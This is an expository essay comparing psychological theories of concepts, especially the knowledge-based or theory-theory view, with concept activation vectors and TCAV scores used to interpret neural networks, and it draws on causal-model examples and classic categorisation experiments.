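# Theory-based concepts and vector explanations of neural networks

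## Human concepts, concept vectors and the question between them

A concept is a representation that a mind uses to classify things and reason about them. Someone who has the concept of a bird can recognise a robin and guess that an unfamiliar species of bird lays eggs. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what such a representation contains. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, now also use the word "concept" for something they look for inside these networks. Many of their methods represent a concept as a single direction in a space of numbers.

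The word "concept" may not mean the same thing in psychology as it does in vector explanations of neural networks. Many psychologists hold that causal and explanatory knowledge is part of a concept, so that "bird" includes some idea, perhaps vague or mistaken, of why birds have wings. It is much less clear whether a concept vector learned from pictures of birds includes anything like that knowledge.

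### Concepts and categories

In *Categories and Concepts* (2025), a chapter of Noba's online textbook, psychologist Gregory Murphy uses trucks to distinguish categories from concepts. The category of trucks is out in the world, while the concept of trucks is in someone's head, and the two can fail to match. Laurence and Margolis, in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (1999), point to people who once blamed smallpox on evil spirits or divine retribution. We can say those people were badly wrong about smallpox only if they were thinking about the same disease we are.

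Research on explaining neural networks uses the word "concept" more loosely. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna et al., 2025) repeats a definition that covers any abstraction, such as a colour, an object or an idea. Its own classification includes clusters of similar inputs and pieces of training images. Concept vectors in their original form represent what the survey calls symbolic concepts, which are attributes people name in advance, such as a beak or stripes.

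Three older views differ on what a human concept contains. On the definitional view, a concept is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so "bachelor" applies to anything that is unmarried, male and adult. On the prototype view, a concept is a weighted summary of the features that members of the category tend to have, and a thing belongs to the category if it matches the summary well enough. On the exemplar view, a person compares a new thing with remembered examples and adds up the similarities, without using a summary.

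Few concepts have turned out to have definitions. Murphy once knew a dog that lost her bark with age, and nobody doubted that she was still a dog. People also reliably find robins better examples of birds than penguins, and the definitional view doesn't explain why. The prototype and exemplar views explain this easily because both rest on similarity, which comes in degrees. Laurence and Margolis work through one measure, from the psychologist Amos Tversky, which counts the features two things share and subtracts the features that only one of them has. For example, a comparison could use six features of birds: flying, singing, laying eggs, being small, nesting in trees and eating insects. With every weight set to one, a robin has all six and scores 6, while a chicken only lays eggs and scores 1 − 5 = −4.

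That sum doesn't capture why an animal that flies should also tend to be small or to nest in trees. Supporters of the knowledge-based view start from this gap and hold that causal and explanatory knowledge organises a concept. In the best-known statement of the view, Murphy and Douglas Medin (1985) argue that similarity alone cannot explain why some groupings make sense to people and others do not. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses flu as an example. People who know about flu know that it involves a virus and a runny nose, and also that the virus makes the nose run. According to the same entry, the dispute has since eased, and researchers now generally accept that prototypes, exemplars and explanatory knowledge all play some part in how people classify and infer.

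The knowledge-based view is also called the theory-theory of concepts, a confusing label. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, the label goes back to the philosopher Adam Morton, who proposed in 1980 that people predict and explain one another's behaviour using an everyday theory of beliefs, intentions and emotions. Psychologists still use "theory-theory" for that account of how we understand other minds. The theory-theory of concepts is a separate claim about concepts of all kinds, including those of birds and flu.

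### Activations and the direction of a concept

An image-recognition network takes in the pixels of a picture as a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". The list that a layer produces for a picture is the picture's activation at that layer. If a layer has two units, the activation is a pair of numbers, which one can plot as a point on paper. Real layers have thousands of units, so the activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The same geometry applies in that space, although nobody can draw it.

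A direction in this space specifies a change to many units at once, in fixed proportions. The direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, raises the first unit by 0.6 for every 0.8 it adds to the second. Some earlier methods looked for concepts in single units. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work in which weighted combinations of units represented a concept better than single units did.

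The standard way to find such a direction comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network that recognises zebras relies on stripes. The analyst first collects a probe set, with pictures of striped things as positive examples and random pictures as negative ones. The set can be small; Kim and colleagues used about 30 images from a search engine in some experiments. "Striped" need not be one of the network's training labels.

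Next the analyst feeds every picture in the probe set to the unchanged network and records the activations at one chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier on these activations. The classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture striped if the total passes a threshold. The boundary between "striped" and "not striped" is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent, in higher dimensions.

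The last step is to take the normal to that boundary, the vector perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side. Scaled to length one, this is the concept activation vector, or CAV, for stripes at that layer. Moving an activation in this direction takes it away from the boundary fastest, and so raises the classifier's score for stripes fastest.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to compute a CAV, which needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones. A CAV computed this way clearly resembles a prototype, since it comes from averages over examples. Kim and colleagues also used CAVs to measure similarity. They learned a CAV from pictures labelled "CEO", ranked pictures of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with it, and found pinstripes in the top three places.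 They suggest that suits and ties may be the reason. If so, the CAV had captured a real regularity in what chief executives wear in photographs, but hardly anyone would explain what a chief executive is by describing those clothes.

### From a direction to a score

If the linear classifier separates the two sets of pictures well, the layer holds information about stripes, but the network may not use that information. Lee and colleagues relay this warning about probing, a close relative of the CAV method, because the classifier is separate from the network and may pick up a correlation that plays no part in the network's own computation. Schnoor and colleagues therefore use the classifier's accuracy to assess whether the network encodes the concept, and the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") to assess whether the concept matters to a prediction.

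To compute the score for stripes and zebras, the analyst takes a set of zebra pictures and calculates a gradient for each. The gradient lists, for each unit in the layer, the rate at which the zebra score changes as that unit's activation rises. The analyst then multiplies the gradient by the CAV, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is the directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves a very small distance along the CAV. In symbols, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the activation for picture x, h turns activations into the zebra score and v is the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero.

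In a toy example with invented numbers, the layer has two units, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra pictures. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a slightly different CAV.

| Picture | Gradient | Derivative along (0.6, 0.8) | Derivative along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
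| 5 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With the first CAV, four of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) give the usual interpretation of such scores in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes predictions towards the class, a score near 0 means that it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

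The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Suppose the gradient for picture 3 were (20, −20). Its derivative would fall to −4.0 and the average over the five pictures would drop from 0.52 to −0.24, but the score would still be 0.8. So a concept can count as a positive influence on a class while its average effect is negative. Kim and colleagues noted that a measure could also account for size, but chose the sign version because it is easy to interpret across a whole class.

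The last column of the table shows another weakness. The two CAVs are only about 16 degrees apart, a difference that could come just from redrawing the random pictures in the negative set, yet the score goes from 0.8 to 1.0 because one derivative close to zero changed sign. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that in practice an analyst may get 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next from the same network and concept. They proved that the variance of the CAV shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random examples, but the score need not become stable as a result. Schnoor and colleagues compare the verdict on a neutral concept to a coin flip that more data does not make reliable, and propose replacing the hard count of signs with a smooth one.

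Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept only the concepts whose scores differed significantly from 0.5. This screens out directions that don't matter to the network's predictions, but it cannot show whether a remaining direction represents stripes or something that tends to come with stripes.

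### Observing and intervening

To state that last worry exactly, one needs a way to write down the difference between correlation and causation. The usual tool is a structural causal model. It has a set of variables and, for each variable with causes inside the model, an equation that computes its value from those causes, sometimes with a random input added. One can draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as overriding its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations alone. On the graph, this removes every arrow into the variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the intervention with a "do-operator", as do(X = x).

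*To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on smart homes, uses the example of a heater and the temperature of a room. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the heater is on half the time, and that the room is warm 90% of the time when the heater is on and 20% of the time when it is off. Overall, the room is warm 55% of the time. If someone walks in and finds it warm, the probability that the heater is on is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Now suppose that someone makes the room warm by other means, whatever the heater is doing. The probability that the heater is on stays at 0.5, because the arrow runs from heater to temperature and forcing the temperature does not affect the heater. In symbols, P(on | warm) is about 0.82 and P(on | do(warm)) is 0.5. Forcing the heater on or off does affect the temperature, since P(warm | do(on)) is 0.9 and P(warm | do(off)) is 0.2.

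Mooij and colleagues discuss the same asymmetry between altitude and temperature in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014). Altitude affects temperature, but heating a mountain village does not change its altitude. Hardt and Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), caution that do-notation makes an intervention look like ordinary conditional probability, although acting on a variable is fundamentally different from observing it.

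In the heater case, observing that the heater is on and switching it on give the same probability of a warm room, 0.9. They match only because nothing else in the model affects both the heater and the room's warmth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a common cause. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that makes her likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days. If she intervenes to set whether she eats a banana, the chance is 0.26 either way, because bananas don't affect her migraines.

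Zebras live on grassland, so stripes and dry grass appear in the same photographs. A classifier trained only on such photographs may learn a direction that mixes the two. Some researchers therefore prefer to change the concept itself and see how the network's output changes. The average change in the output is called the causal concept effect.

The causal concept effect measures how a concept such as stripes changes a network's output. Even a perfect measurement of it would not show whether the network represents the causal relations within a concept, such as a virus causing a runny nose. The knowledge-based view concerns these relations, which are closer to what the psychologists had in mind. A network might respond strongly to runny noses when it diagnoses flu without representing that the virus causes them.

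Murphy's chapter for Noba describes two made-up kinds of building, donkers and blegdavs. Donkers are underwater, and the divers who live in them keep fish as pets and get there by submarine. Blegdavs are in the desert, and farmers live in them with polar bears and also get there by submarine. People learn concepts like the donker quite a bit faster than concepts like the blegdav, because the donker's features make sense together. The CAV procedure would run the same way on pictures of either building and return one vector for each.

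The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" for the representation itself and "conception" for the information a thinker has stored with it. On that usage, a vector could still be the concept, with the explanatory knowledge somewhere else in the network. But Poeta and colleagues recommend concept-based explanations partly because they resemble the way humans reason and explain. Kim and colleagues go further and model human thought as a vector space of its own, with interpretation translating the network's vector space into it. These claims depend on what human concepts are like. If a concept includes knowledge of why its features go together, how much of the concept does a vector explanation show?

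## The view that explanatory knowledge holds concepts together

Diamonds seem to belong together as a category, and so do otters, but the things on the left side of someone's desk, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, do not. In their 1985 paper, Murphy and Medin called this quality of belonging together conceptual coherence. To explain where it comes from, they proposed that a concept is coherent to the extent that it fits people's background knowledge, which they also called naive theories of the world.

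They used the word "theory" loosely. In a passage that Laurence and Margolis quote, they applied it to "any of a host of mental 'explanations'", including knowledge of what causes what, of how everyday events usually unfold, of rules, and of science learned from books. A naive theory can be sketchy or false.

One of their examples comes from the dietary laws in Leviticus, which class camels, ostriches, crocodiles, sharks and eels as unclean, and gazelles, most fish and some locusts as clean. The unclean animals don't look much alike, but the anthropologist Mary Douglas had suggested that the laws follow from a belief about how the animals of each habitat ought to move. Water animals should have fins and scales and swim, birds should fly, and land animals should walk or jump on four legs. An ostrich is unclean because it doesn't fly. To a reader who knows the idea behind the laws, the list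 no longer looks arbitrary, and they can guess that a penguin would be unclean.

### Why similarity is not enough

Murphy and Medin argue that resemblance can't explain why the members of a category belong together, because nobody can judge a resemblance without first choosing which attributes to compare. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 1,000 kilograms. They also both weigh less than 1,001 kilograms, a person can drop either one, and neither can hear. This list could go on forever, so plums and lawnmowers share as many attributes as anyone cares to count. People ignore such attributes in practice, but similarity can't explain why, because it can't be measured until the attributes have been chosen.

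The same problem arises with the weights. A zebra is more like a horse than like a barber pole, unless stripes have enough weight. Suppose a zebra has stripes, four legs, a mane and a diet of grass. A horse has all of these except the stripes, and a barber pole has stripes and hangs outside a shop. On Tversky's measure, with every weight set to one, the zebra scores 3 − 1 = 2 against the horse and 1 − 4 = −3 against the pole. If stripes have a weight of five, the scores become 3 − 5 = −2 and 5 − 4 = 1, and the zebra is now more like the pole. The order flips once the weight of stripes passes 3.5, and the formula doesn't determine what that weight should be.

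Many prototype models give an attribute more weight if more members of the category have it. The psychologist Frank Keil and the philosopher Robert Wilson (2000) give a counterexample in *The Concept Concept*. Almost every tyre anyone has seen is black, yet adults and children are sure that being black has nothing to do with being a tyre. Some dogs have lost a leg, but having four legs still seems central to the idea of a dog. Keil and Wilson suggest that people are responding to what an attribute does. A red video cassette would work as well as a black one, while an oddly shaped one might not fit the machine.

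Something other than similarity must therefore determine which attributes are compared and how much weight each gets, and Murphy and Medin hold that naive theories do this. If they are right, people may find otters alike partly because they already regard them as one kind of thing. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024), in *Conceptual Coherence*, note that several psychologists concluded from this that similarity is a by-product of coherence.

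The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if similarity cannot determine its own weights, something other than a theory might. Human eyes and ears make some attributes stand out before anyone has a theory about them, and Murphy and Medin accept that perception limits which attributes people notice. They also keep similarity, and their approach mostly adds to the older one. In their account, people match attributes and also draw inferences, and they store correlations between attributes along with the principles that determine which correlations they notice. They object that perception and similarity alone leave too many possible concepts open.

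Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors think that covariation, the way attributes change together across the members of a category, explains the coherence of concepts better than theories do. Among birds, for instance, beak shape varies with diet. The more attributes covary, the fewer dimensions it takes to summarise the category, and the more coherent the concept seems. They also ask supporters of naive theories where the theories come from, and why people have one everyday biology instead of another that fits the same facts.

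Both questions are fair, but covariation also has a selection problem. The world contains far more correlations than people notice, so we still need to explain why people see a bird's beak and diet as connected but overlook many other pairings.

### What a naive theory does

Most people's idea of wood includes "flammable", but hardly anyone's idea of money does, even though banknotes also burn. A plain record of the facts would list the attribute under both. Murphy and Medin explain the difference by how people use them. Burning matters for heating a house and for building one safely, but it has almost no bearing on buying and selling.

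Theories also explain why attributes go together. A prototype of a bird can include both wings and flight without including the fact that wings make flight possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the further example of sports cars, which have big engines and sleek shapes, are fast and noisy, and cost a lot. People can say how these attributes are connected. The engine and the shape make the car fast, the engine makes it noisy, and the speed and looks help explain the price.

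A defender of similarity could answer that relations are just more attributes, so "has wings that let it fly" can be added to the list and similarity calculated as before. Murphy and Medin respond that this makes the first problem worse, because there are even more relations among attributes than there are attributes. A bird's wings are also wider than its beak and higher than its feet, and nobody thinks these relations matter. If a theory determines which relations do matter, then the theory explains the coherence, and the similarity score only reflects the theory's selection.

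Their best-known example concerns classification. At a party, a man jumps into the swimming pool with all his clothes on, and the other guests conclude that he is drunk. Probably none of them had stored "jumps into pools fully dressed" as an attribute of drunk people. They conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did. If a child were struggling in the water, they would reach a different conclusion from the same jump. A process that only compared the man with stored information about drunk people would have trouble distinguishing the two cases.

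### Prior knowledge in the laboratory

The 1985 paper's argument was mostly abstract, and much of the experimental support came later. The made-up buildings in Murphy's chapter for Noba are part of this work. In *The Locus of Knowledge Effects in Concept-Learning* (Murphy and Allopenna, 1994), people learned three kinds of new categories. Some had meaningless features, and others had meaningful features from unrelated domains. The third kind, which Murphy and Allopenna called integrated, had meaningful features that common knowledge ties together. For example, an integrated category might be vehicles that are made in Norway, have heavy insulation and treads, are white and drive on glaciers.

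People learned the integrated categories best. Surprisingly, meaningful features were hardly any easier to learn than meaningless ones when nothing connected them. In a further experiment, features from a single domain that were otherwise unrelated were as hard to learn as the unconnected features. So neither familiarity with the features nor a shared topic explains the advantage of the integrated categories.

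Murphy and Allopenna also varied how often each feature appeared and then asked people how typical it was. Someone who builds a prototype by tallying features should rate the frequent ones as more typical. People who had learned integrated categories did not, and Murphy and Allopenna suggest that they had stored a general scheme, such as "vehicle for the Arctic", instead of a tally. The ratings give evidence about what the concept contains, which the speed of learning alone would not.

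People know many facts about real categories, such as dogs or cars, that they can't explain. In *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge*, Kaplan and Murphy (2000) therefore gave each example one feature that fitted a theme and five "rote" features that did not. In five of their six experiments, they found that this small amount of knowledge could still speed up learning. People with this knowledge also learned the rote features.

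Prior knowledge can even reverse which rule is easier to learn. People usually find "A and B" easier than "A or B". Pazzani (1991), in *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Concept Acquisition*, tested both kinds of rule with pictures of people with balloons. The "and" rule was that the balloon had to be small and yellow. The "or" rule was that the person had to be an adult or had to have stretched the balloon first. Learners found the "and" rule easier when they thought they were sorting the pictures into an arbitrary class called "alpha", but when they thought they were predicting whether the balloon would inflate, they found the "or" rule easier, because they knew that adults have stronger lungs and that stretching a balloon loosens it.

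These results don't show what kind of knowledge helped people learn. Someone who had noticed that insulation, white paint and treads tend to be found in cold places, but had no idea why, would probably also learn the Arctic vehicle category quickly. A covariation theorist could explain the finding by correlations that people had learned before the experiment.

An experiment by Emilie Lin and Gregory Murphy (1997) is harder to explain this way. They showed two groups the same pictures of an unfamiliar tool called a tuk, which had a loop at one end. One group read that people hunt with a tuk by slipping the loop over an animal's head. The other read that a tuk sprays fertiliser and that the loop is for hanging it up. Both groups then saw tools with parts missing. The hunting group tended to reject a tuk without a loop, while the sprayer group tended to accept it. The effect held even when the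 pictures appeared very briefly and people had to answer fast. Since both groups had seen the same examples, what they had read about the loop's purpose can account for the difference, but how often they had seen the loop can't.

### Conceptual glue

Murphy and Medin sometimes described theories as the glue of concepts. Eric Margolis objected in 1999 that the metaphor covers several distinct problems: what makes a concept useful and informative, what makes it refer to the things it does, what makes a set of objects a single category, and why concepts combine as they do. For each of these, Margolis argues, either no general solution exists or comparing concepts with theories does little to provide one.

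A guest's theory may explain why the guest classifies the man in the swimming pool as drunk, but whether he is drunk depends on the alcohol in his blood. The experiments on learning also concern how people acquire and use categories, not what makes "otter" refer to otters.

Theories do seem to help people combine concepts, though. Many people would expect an Arctic bicycle to have studded tyres, although nobody would list these as typical of either "Arctic" or "bicycle". According to Keil and Wilson, experimenters who changed the causal links between the features of the two concepts could predict how the features of the combination would change. Jerry Fodor, the most persistent philosophical critic of the knowledge-based view, draws the opposite conclusion from such cases. People think of pet fish as living in bowls and eating flakes, although neither is true of pets or fish in general. Fodor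 argues that the meaning of a combined concept should follow from its parts, and a theory of pets plus a theory of fish doesn't yield bowls and flakes. Keil and Wilson reply that combining concepts is complicated whatever concepts are, and that Fodor's own view doesn't help predict the studded tyres.

So Margolis's criticism narrows the view without refuting it. Evidence that explanatory knowledge guides how people learn and classify does not by itself show that this knowledge makes a concept what it is.

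### Concepts in theories and concepts as theories

Supporters of the knowledge-based view disagree about that stronger claim, often without saying so. The weakest version of the view is that concepts are embedded in theories. For example, people have beliefs about electrons, some of which explain things, and the concept of an electron is part of each of these beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this version scarcely controversial, and Laurence and Margolis agree that few would deny it.

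The developmental psychologist Susan Carey makes a bolder claim in her 1985 book on conceptual change in childhood, which Laurence and Margolis quote: "Concepts must be identified by the roles they play in theories." On this constitutive version, the concept of an electron is still part of one's beliefs, but its relations to the other concepts in the theory make it the concept it is. Carey is correspondingly stricter about what counts as a theory than Murphy and Medin, who would count nearly any body of knowledge. She thinks an educated non-scientist has only about a dozen theories, roughly one for each large subject a university might teach, such as psychology, mechanics and biology.

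Carey's studies suggest what a change of theory might look like. When she told four-year-olds that people have an organ called a spleen, they concluded that dogs and bees have one too. But when she told them that a dog or a bee has one, they rarely concluded that people do. Carey thinks this is because young children understand eating, breathing and other bodily processes mainly as things people do, and reason from people to other animals. By age ten, children no longer treat people as the special case, and in her view they have by then built a separate theory of how living bodies work.

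Others think a concept is itself a small theory. Keil wrote in 1989 that most concepts are partial theories, because they include explanations of how their features relate and where they come from. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff gave the fullest account of what counts as a theory. It must posit causes in terms that go beyond the evidence and cohere with it, and it must predict and explain. It must also change as scientific theories do, with people first explaining away results that conflict with it and then replacing it when too many accumulate.

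Gopnik and Meltzoff think infants already do this. Babies of about nine months will search for a hidden toy, but if they have seen it go under one cloth and then under another, they look under the first. Gopnik and Meltzoff think the babies hold a stopgap hypothesis that things will be where they appeared before, and give it up as evidence against it mounts. Laurence and Margolis are sceptical of how much this explains. Gopnik and Meltzoff themselves describe the way scientists arrive at new theories as mysterious, so saying that infants learn by the same process leaves both infant learning and scientific theory change poorly understood.

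One problem with identifying concepts with theories is that a concept would then be part of itself. A theory consists of beliefs, and a belief consists of concepts. If the concept of an electron is a theory of electrons, then that theory contains the belief that electrons have negative charge, and that belief contains the concept of an electron. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors make the related objection that the view is circular, because one needs to know what concepts are before one can say what a theory is.

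Kwong (2006), in *Why Concepts Can't Be Theories*, argues that both ways psychologists have formulated the view have serious problems and that there cannot be a third. Kwong adds that the argument needs no contested philosophical premises, which would make it stronger than Fodor's. But it is weaker against a psychologist who claims only that explanatory knowledge surrounds concepts and affects how people use them.

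The bolder idea may also be workable if a concept is a causal model, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it could be. In such a model, arrows run from causes to effects. A bird's wings and feathers would each have an arrow to its ability to fly. The model consists of features and links, so the concept doesn't have to contain whole beliefs about birds. But we still need to explain what the features are. If "wing" is another concept with its own causal model, the explanation has to stop somewhere, presumably at features that have no such structure.

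### Whether people with different theories can share a concept

Fodor's main objection applies to any version of the view on which theories determine what a concept is. Such versions identify a concept by its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference. Suppose one person thinks animals are entirely physical and a friend thinks some animals have souls. Their theories of animals differ, so "animal" plays different roles in their thinking, and it seems to follow that they have different concepts and aren't disagreeing about animals. The same problem arises for one person over time. Someone who stopped believing that atoms are indivisible would no longer have the concept needed to say what was wrong with that belief.

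Philosophers call this the problem of holism, because a change anywhere in the web of belief could change every concept in it. Murphy and Medin are open to this objection because they write that a description of someone's knowledge and use of a concept must include all its relations to the concepts that depend on it.

Laurence and Margolis explain why Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore reject the natural reply that the two friends need only have similar concepts. Psychologists usually measure the similarity of two concepts by how many features they share. But each feature is itself a concept, and two people share it only if it means the same to both. Similarity measured this way therefore depends on the sameness of meaning it was supposed to replace.

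The psychologist Lance Rips tried splitting a concept into a fixed mental symbol and the changing beliefs attached to it. Laurence and Margolis answer that a symbol can stay the same while its meaning changes completely. If a symbol used to stand for electrons and now stands for ice cream, a person's new beliefs don't contradict the old ones, even though both use the same symbol.

Gopnik and Meltzoff are willing to accept the conclusion, and find it plausible that adults partly cannot understand young children, much as the physics of one era can be hard to state in the terms of another. Carey later took a middle position, distinguishing a concept's role in inference, which changes, from its reference, which can stay fixed. On her account, the two friends do disagree, because both are thinking about the same animals.

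Keil and Wilson question whether the web is as tightly connected as the objection requires. They compare it to the solar system, where every body pulls on every other, but we can understand a planet and its moons almost completely on their own. Beliefs about how solid objects move form one dense cluster and beliefs about minds form another, with few links between them. This clustering is a good reason to expect that most changes of belief leave most concepts unchanged. It doesn't answer the objection for changes inside a cluster, such as the discovery that atoms have parts.

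Carey's distinction handles the holism objection better, but it gives theories a smaller role. If reference is what people share, and a causal connection to the world fixes reference, then theories aren't needed to explain what people share. That brings the view closer to Fodor's, on which the concept "dog" is the concept it is because of a lawful connection between dogs and thoughts about dogs. The psychologists still reject Fodor's further claim that most concepts have no internal structure. Their position doesn't have to settle what makes a concept the concept it is, because the experiments on learning and classification don't require an answer. The experiments support the claim that concepts are merely embedded in theories as well as they support the bolder claims, and this weaker claim escapes the holism objection.

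### How little people can explain

Keil himself produced some of the most damaging evidence about everyday theories. With Leonid Rozenblit, he asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people then wrote out step by step how four of these things worked, answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms, which are supposed to hold concepts together, more than their knowledge of other things, such as capital cities, film plots and recipes.

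Keil and Wilson concede that it is "clearly nuts" to think people have explicit, worked-out theories behind most of their concepts. Many adults believe that the seasons depend on the earth's distance from the sun, and also know that Australia has its winter during the British summer. They can hold both beliefs for decades, until someone points out the contradiction. Keil and Wilson think people instead have skeletal "modes of construal", which are rough and often unspoken expectations about what sort of cause matters in a domain. These expectations are enough to choose between two explanations or to guess which properties will carry over from one case to the next.

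People often know little about the things they think about, which is a serious problem for the view that theories fix what concepts refer to. Laurence and Margolis point out that most people's theory of birds amounts to a vague belief that something hidden, perhaps genetic, makes a bird a bird. Their theories of dogs, bears and antelopes are the same except for the name, so the theories can't make these concepts pick out different animals. Some concepts seem to come with almost no theory. For example, a person can learn about the Higgs boson from a newspaper and think about it without knowing any particle physics.

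Murphy and Medin's claims about learning and classification require only rough explanatory knowledge. A rough idea of the Arctic is enough to connect a vehicle's treads with driving on glaciers, and in Kaplan and Murphy's experiments, one connected feature in six could make a category easier to learn. Someone who can't explain how a zipper works still knows that the teeth hold it shut and that its colour doesn't matter.

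## Hidden essences and causal models of categories

Children know even less than adults about how animals work, but by about age ten, many are sure that a raccoon is still a raccoon whatever anyone does to its fur. The best-known evidence for this, which Frank Keil published in 1989, suggested that even a sketchy theory of animals includes the idea that something inside an animal makes it what it is. Psychologists have since tried to work out exactly what people believe about such hidden causes and how these beliefs affect the way they classify things.

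### Turning a raccoon into a skunk

Keil told children stories about doctors who operated on animals and objects. In one story, the doctors shaved off some of a raccoon's fur, dyed the rest black, bleached a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly stuff inside it. The child saw pictures of the animal before and after, and had to say whether it was now a skunk or a raccoon. In another story, the doctors sawed the handle and spout off a coffeepot, cut a window in it and filled it with bird food. The child had to say whether the object was now a coffeepot or a birdfeeder.

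According to JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a teaching guide to the method, the experimenter also asks children to explain their answers, and two people score the explanations from 1 to 3. Children who say the animal is a skunk because it is stinky and stripy score 1, and children who can't decide score 2. Those who say it is still a raccoon, whatever it looks like on the outside, score 3. The guide says that children aged five, seven and nine usually accept that the coffeepot has become a birdfeeder. Five-year-olds also tend to accept that the raccoon has become a skunk, or can't decide, but older children increasingly insist that it hasn't.

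Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, repeated the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and also asked what the animal's babies would look like. The seven-year-olds usually said everything had changed and the babies would look like the altered animal. The ten-year-olds and adults often said the animal was what it had always been and would have babies like its old self. They said the same about unfamiliar animals, such as a bird called the hoatzin, after surgeons had made it look like a goose. People who have never heard of a hoatzin can't have learned from examples what its chicks look like, so Asplin argues that they were applying a general rule about living things.

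Similarity doesn't easily explain why the coffeepot is judged to have changed category and the raccoon isn't, since the doctors transformed the appearance of both. The age trend is harder to interpret, because a five-year-old who thinks the raccoon has become a skunk may have no theory of animals, or may have one and think surgery can change an animal's insides. Keil also found that even the youngest children mostly denied that a horse in a zebra costume had become a zebra, which suggests they already had some idea of which changes matter.

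### Inferring from the kind or from the looks

Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman (1986) showed that four-year-olds can also look past appearances if someone tells them what kind of thing they are looking at. In one example, a child saw pictures of a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked much more like the dolphin than the tropical fish. The experimenter called both the shark and the tropical fish "fish". The child learned that the tropical fish breathes under water and that the dolphin comes up for air, and then had to say how the shark breathes. Across many sets of pictures, the children based their answers on kind rather than looks about two-thirds of the time.

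The children might just have been matching the word "fish", so Gelman and Markman ran a version that used different words for members of the same kind, such as "rock" and "stone". The children still tended to base their answers on kind. They did not do so when the question was about something that doesn't depend on kind, such as weight.

Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher have argued that young children treat a name as just another attribute, though one that counts heavily, so things with the same name seem more similar to them. This could explain the answers about breathing. It doesn't explain as easily why the children ignored the name when asked about weight, because a shared name should make two things seem more similar whatever the question.

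Gelman and Markman's four-year-olds look past appearances when Keil's five-year-olds often don't, but the two groups had different tasks. Keil's children had to work out what the animal was, while Gelman and Markman's already knew and only had to infer its other properties. A child could believe that things of the same kind share hidden properties and still be bad at telling which kind an animal belongs to.

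### The pizza and the quarter

Rips (1989) looked for cases in which adults' classifications differ from their judgments of similarity. He asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, bigger than a quarter (the American 25-cent coin) but smaller than most pizzas. People tended to say that the object was more similar to a quarter. But when others were asked which it was more likely to be, they tended to choose the pizza. A pizza can be almost any size, while the government fixes the size of a quarter.

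If similarity determined classification, the two answers should have matched. But people could choose the pizza without knowing anything about governments or mints, as long as they had noticed that pizzas vary in size and quarters don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and that quarters average 0.955 inches with a standard deviation of 0.01. A three-inch object is then 3 standard deviations from the average pizza and more than 200 from the average quarter, so a purely statistical learner would also choose the pizza. Rips's result is therefore evidence that people don't classify by simple resemblance, but much weaker evidence that they use causal knowledge.

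Rips's result also depends on how the experiment is run. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman (1994) repeated it and found that people's classifications differed from their similarity judgments only when they had to think aloud while deciding. Even then, the difference disappeared if the description included a feature typical of quarters, such as a silver colour. Smith and Sloman concluded that people can classify by a rule, such as "quarters can't be that big", but often go by similarity unless something prompts them to reason. Their results suggest that people set similarity aside less often than Rips's experiment implied.

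### An essence that people can't describe

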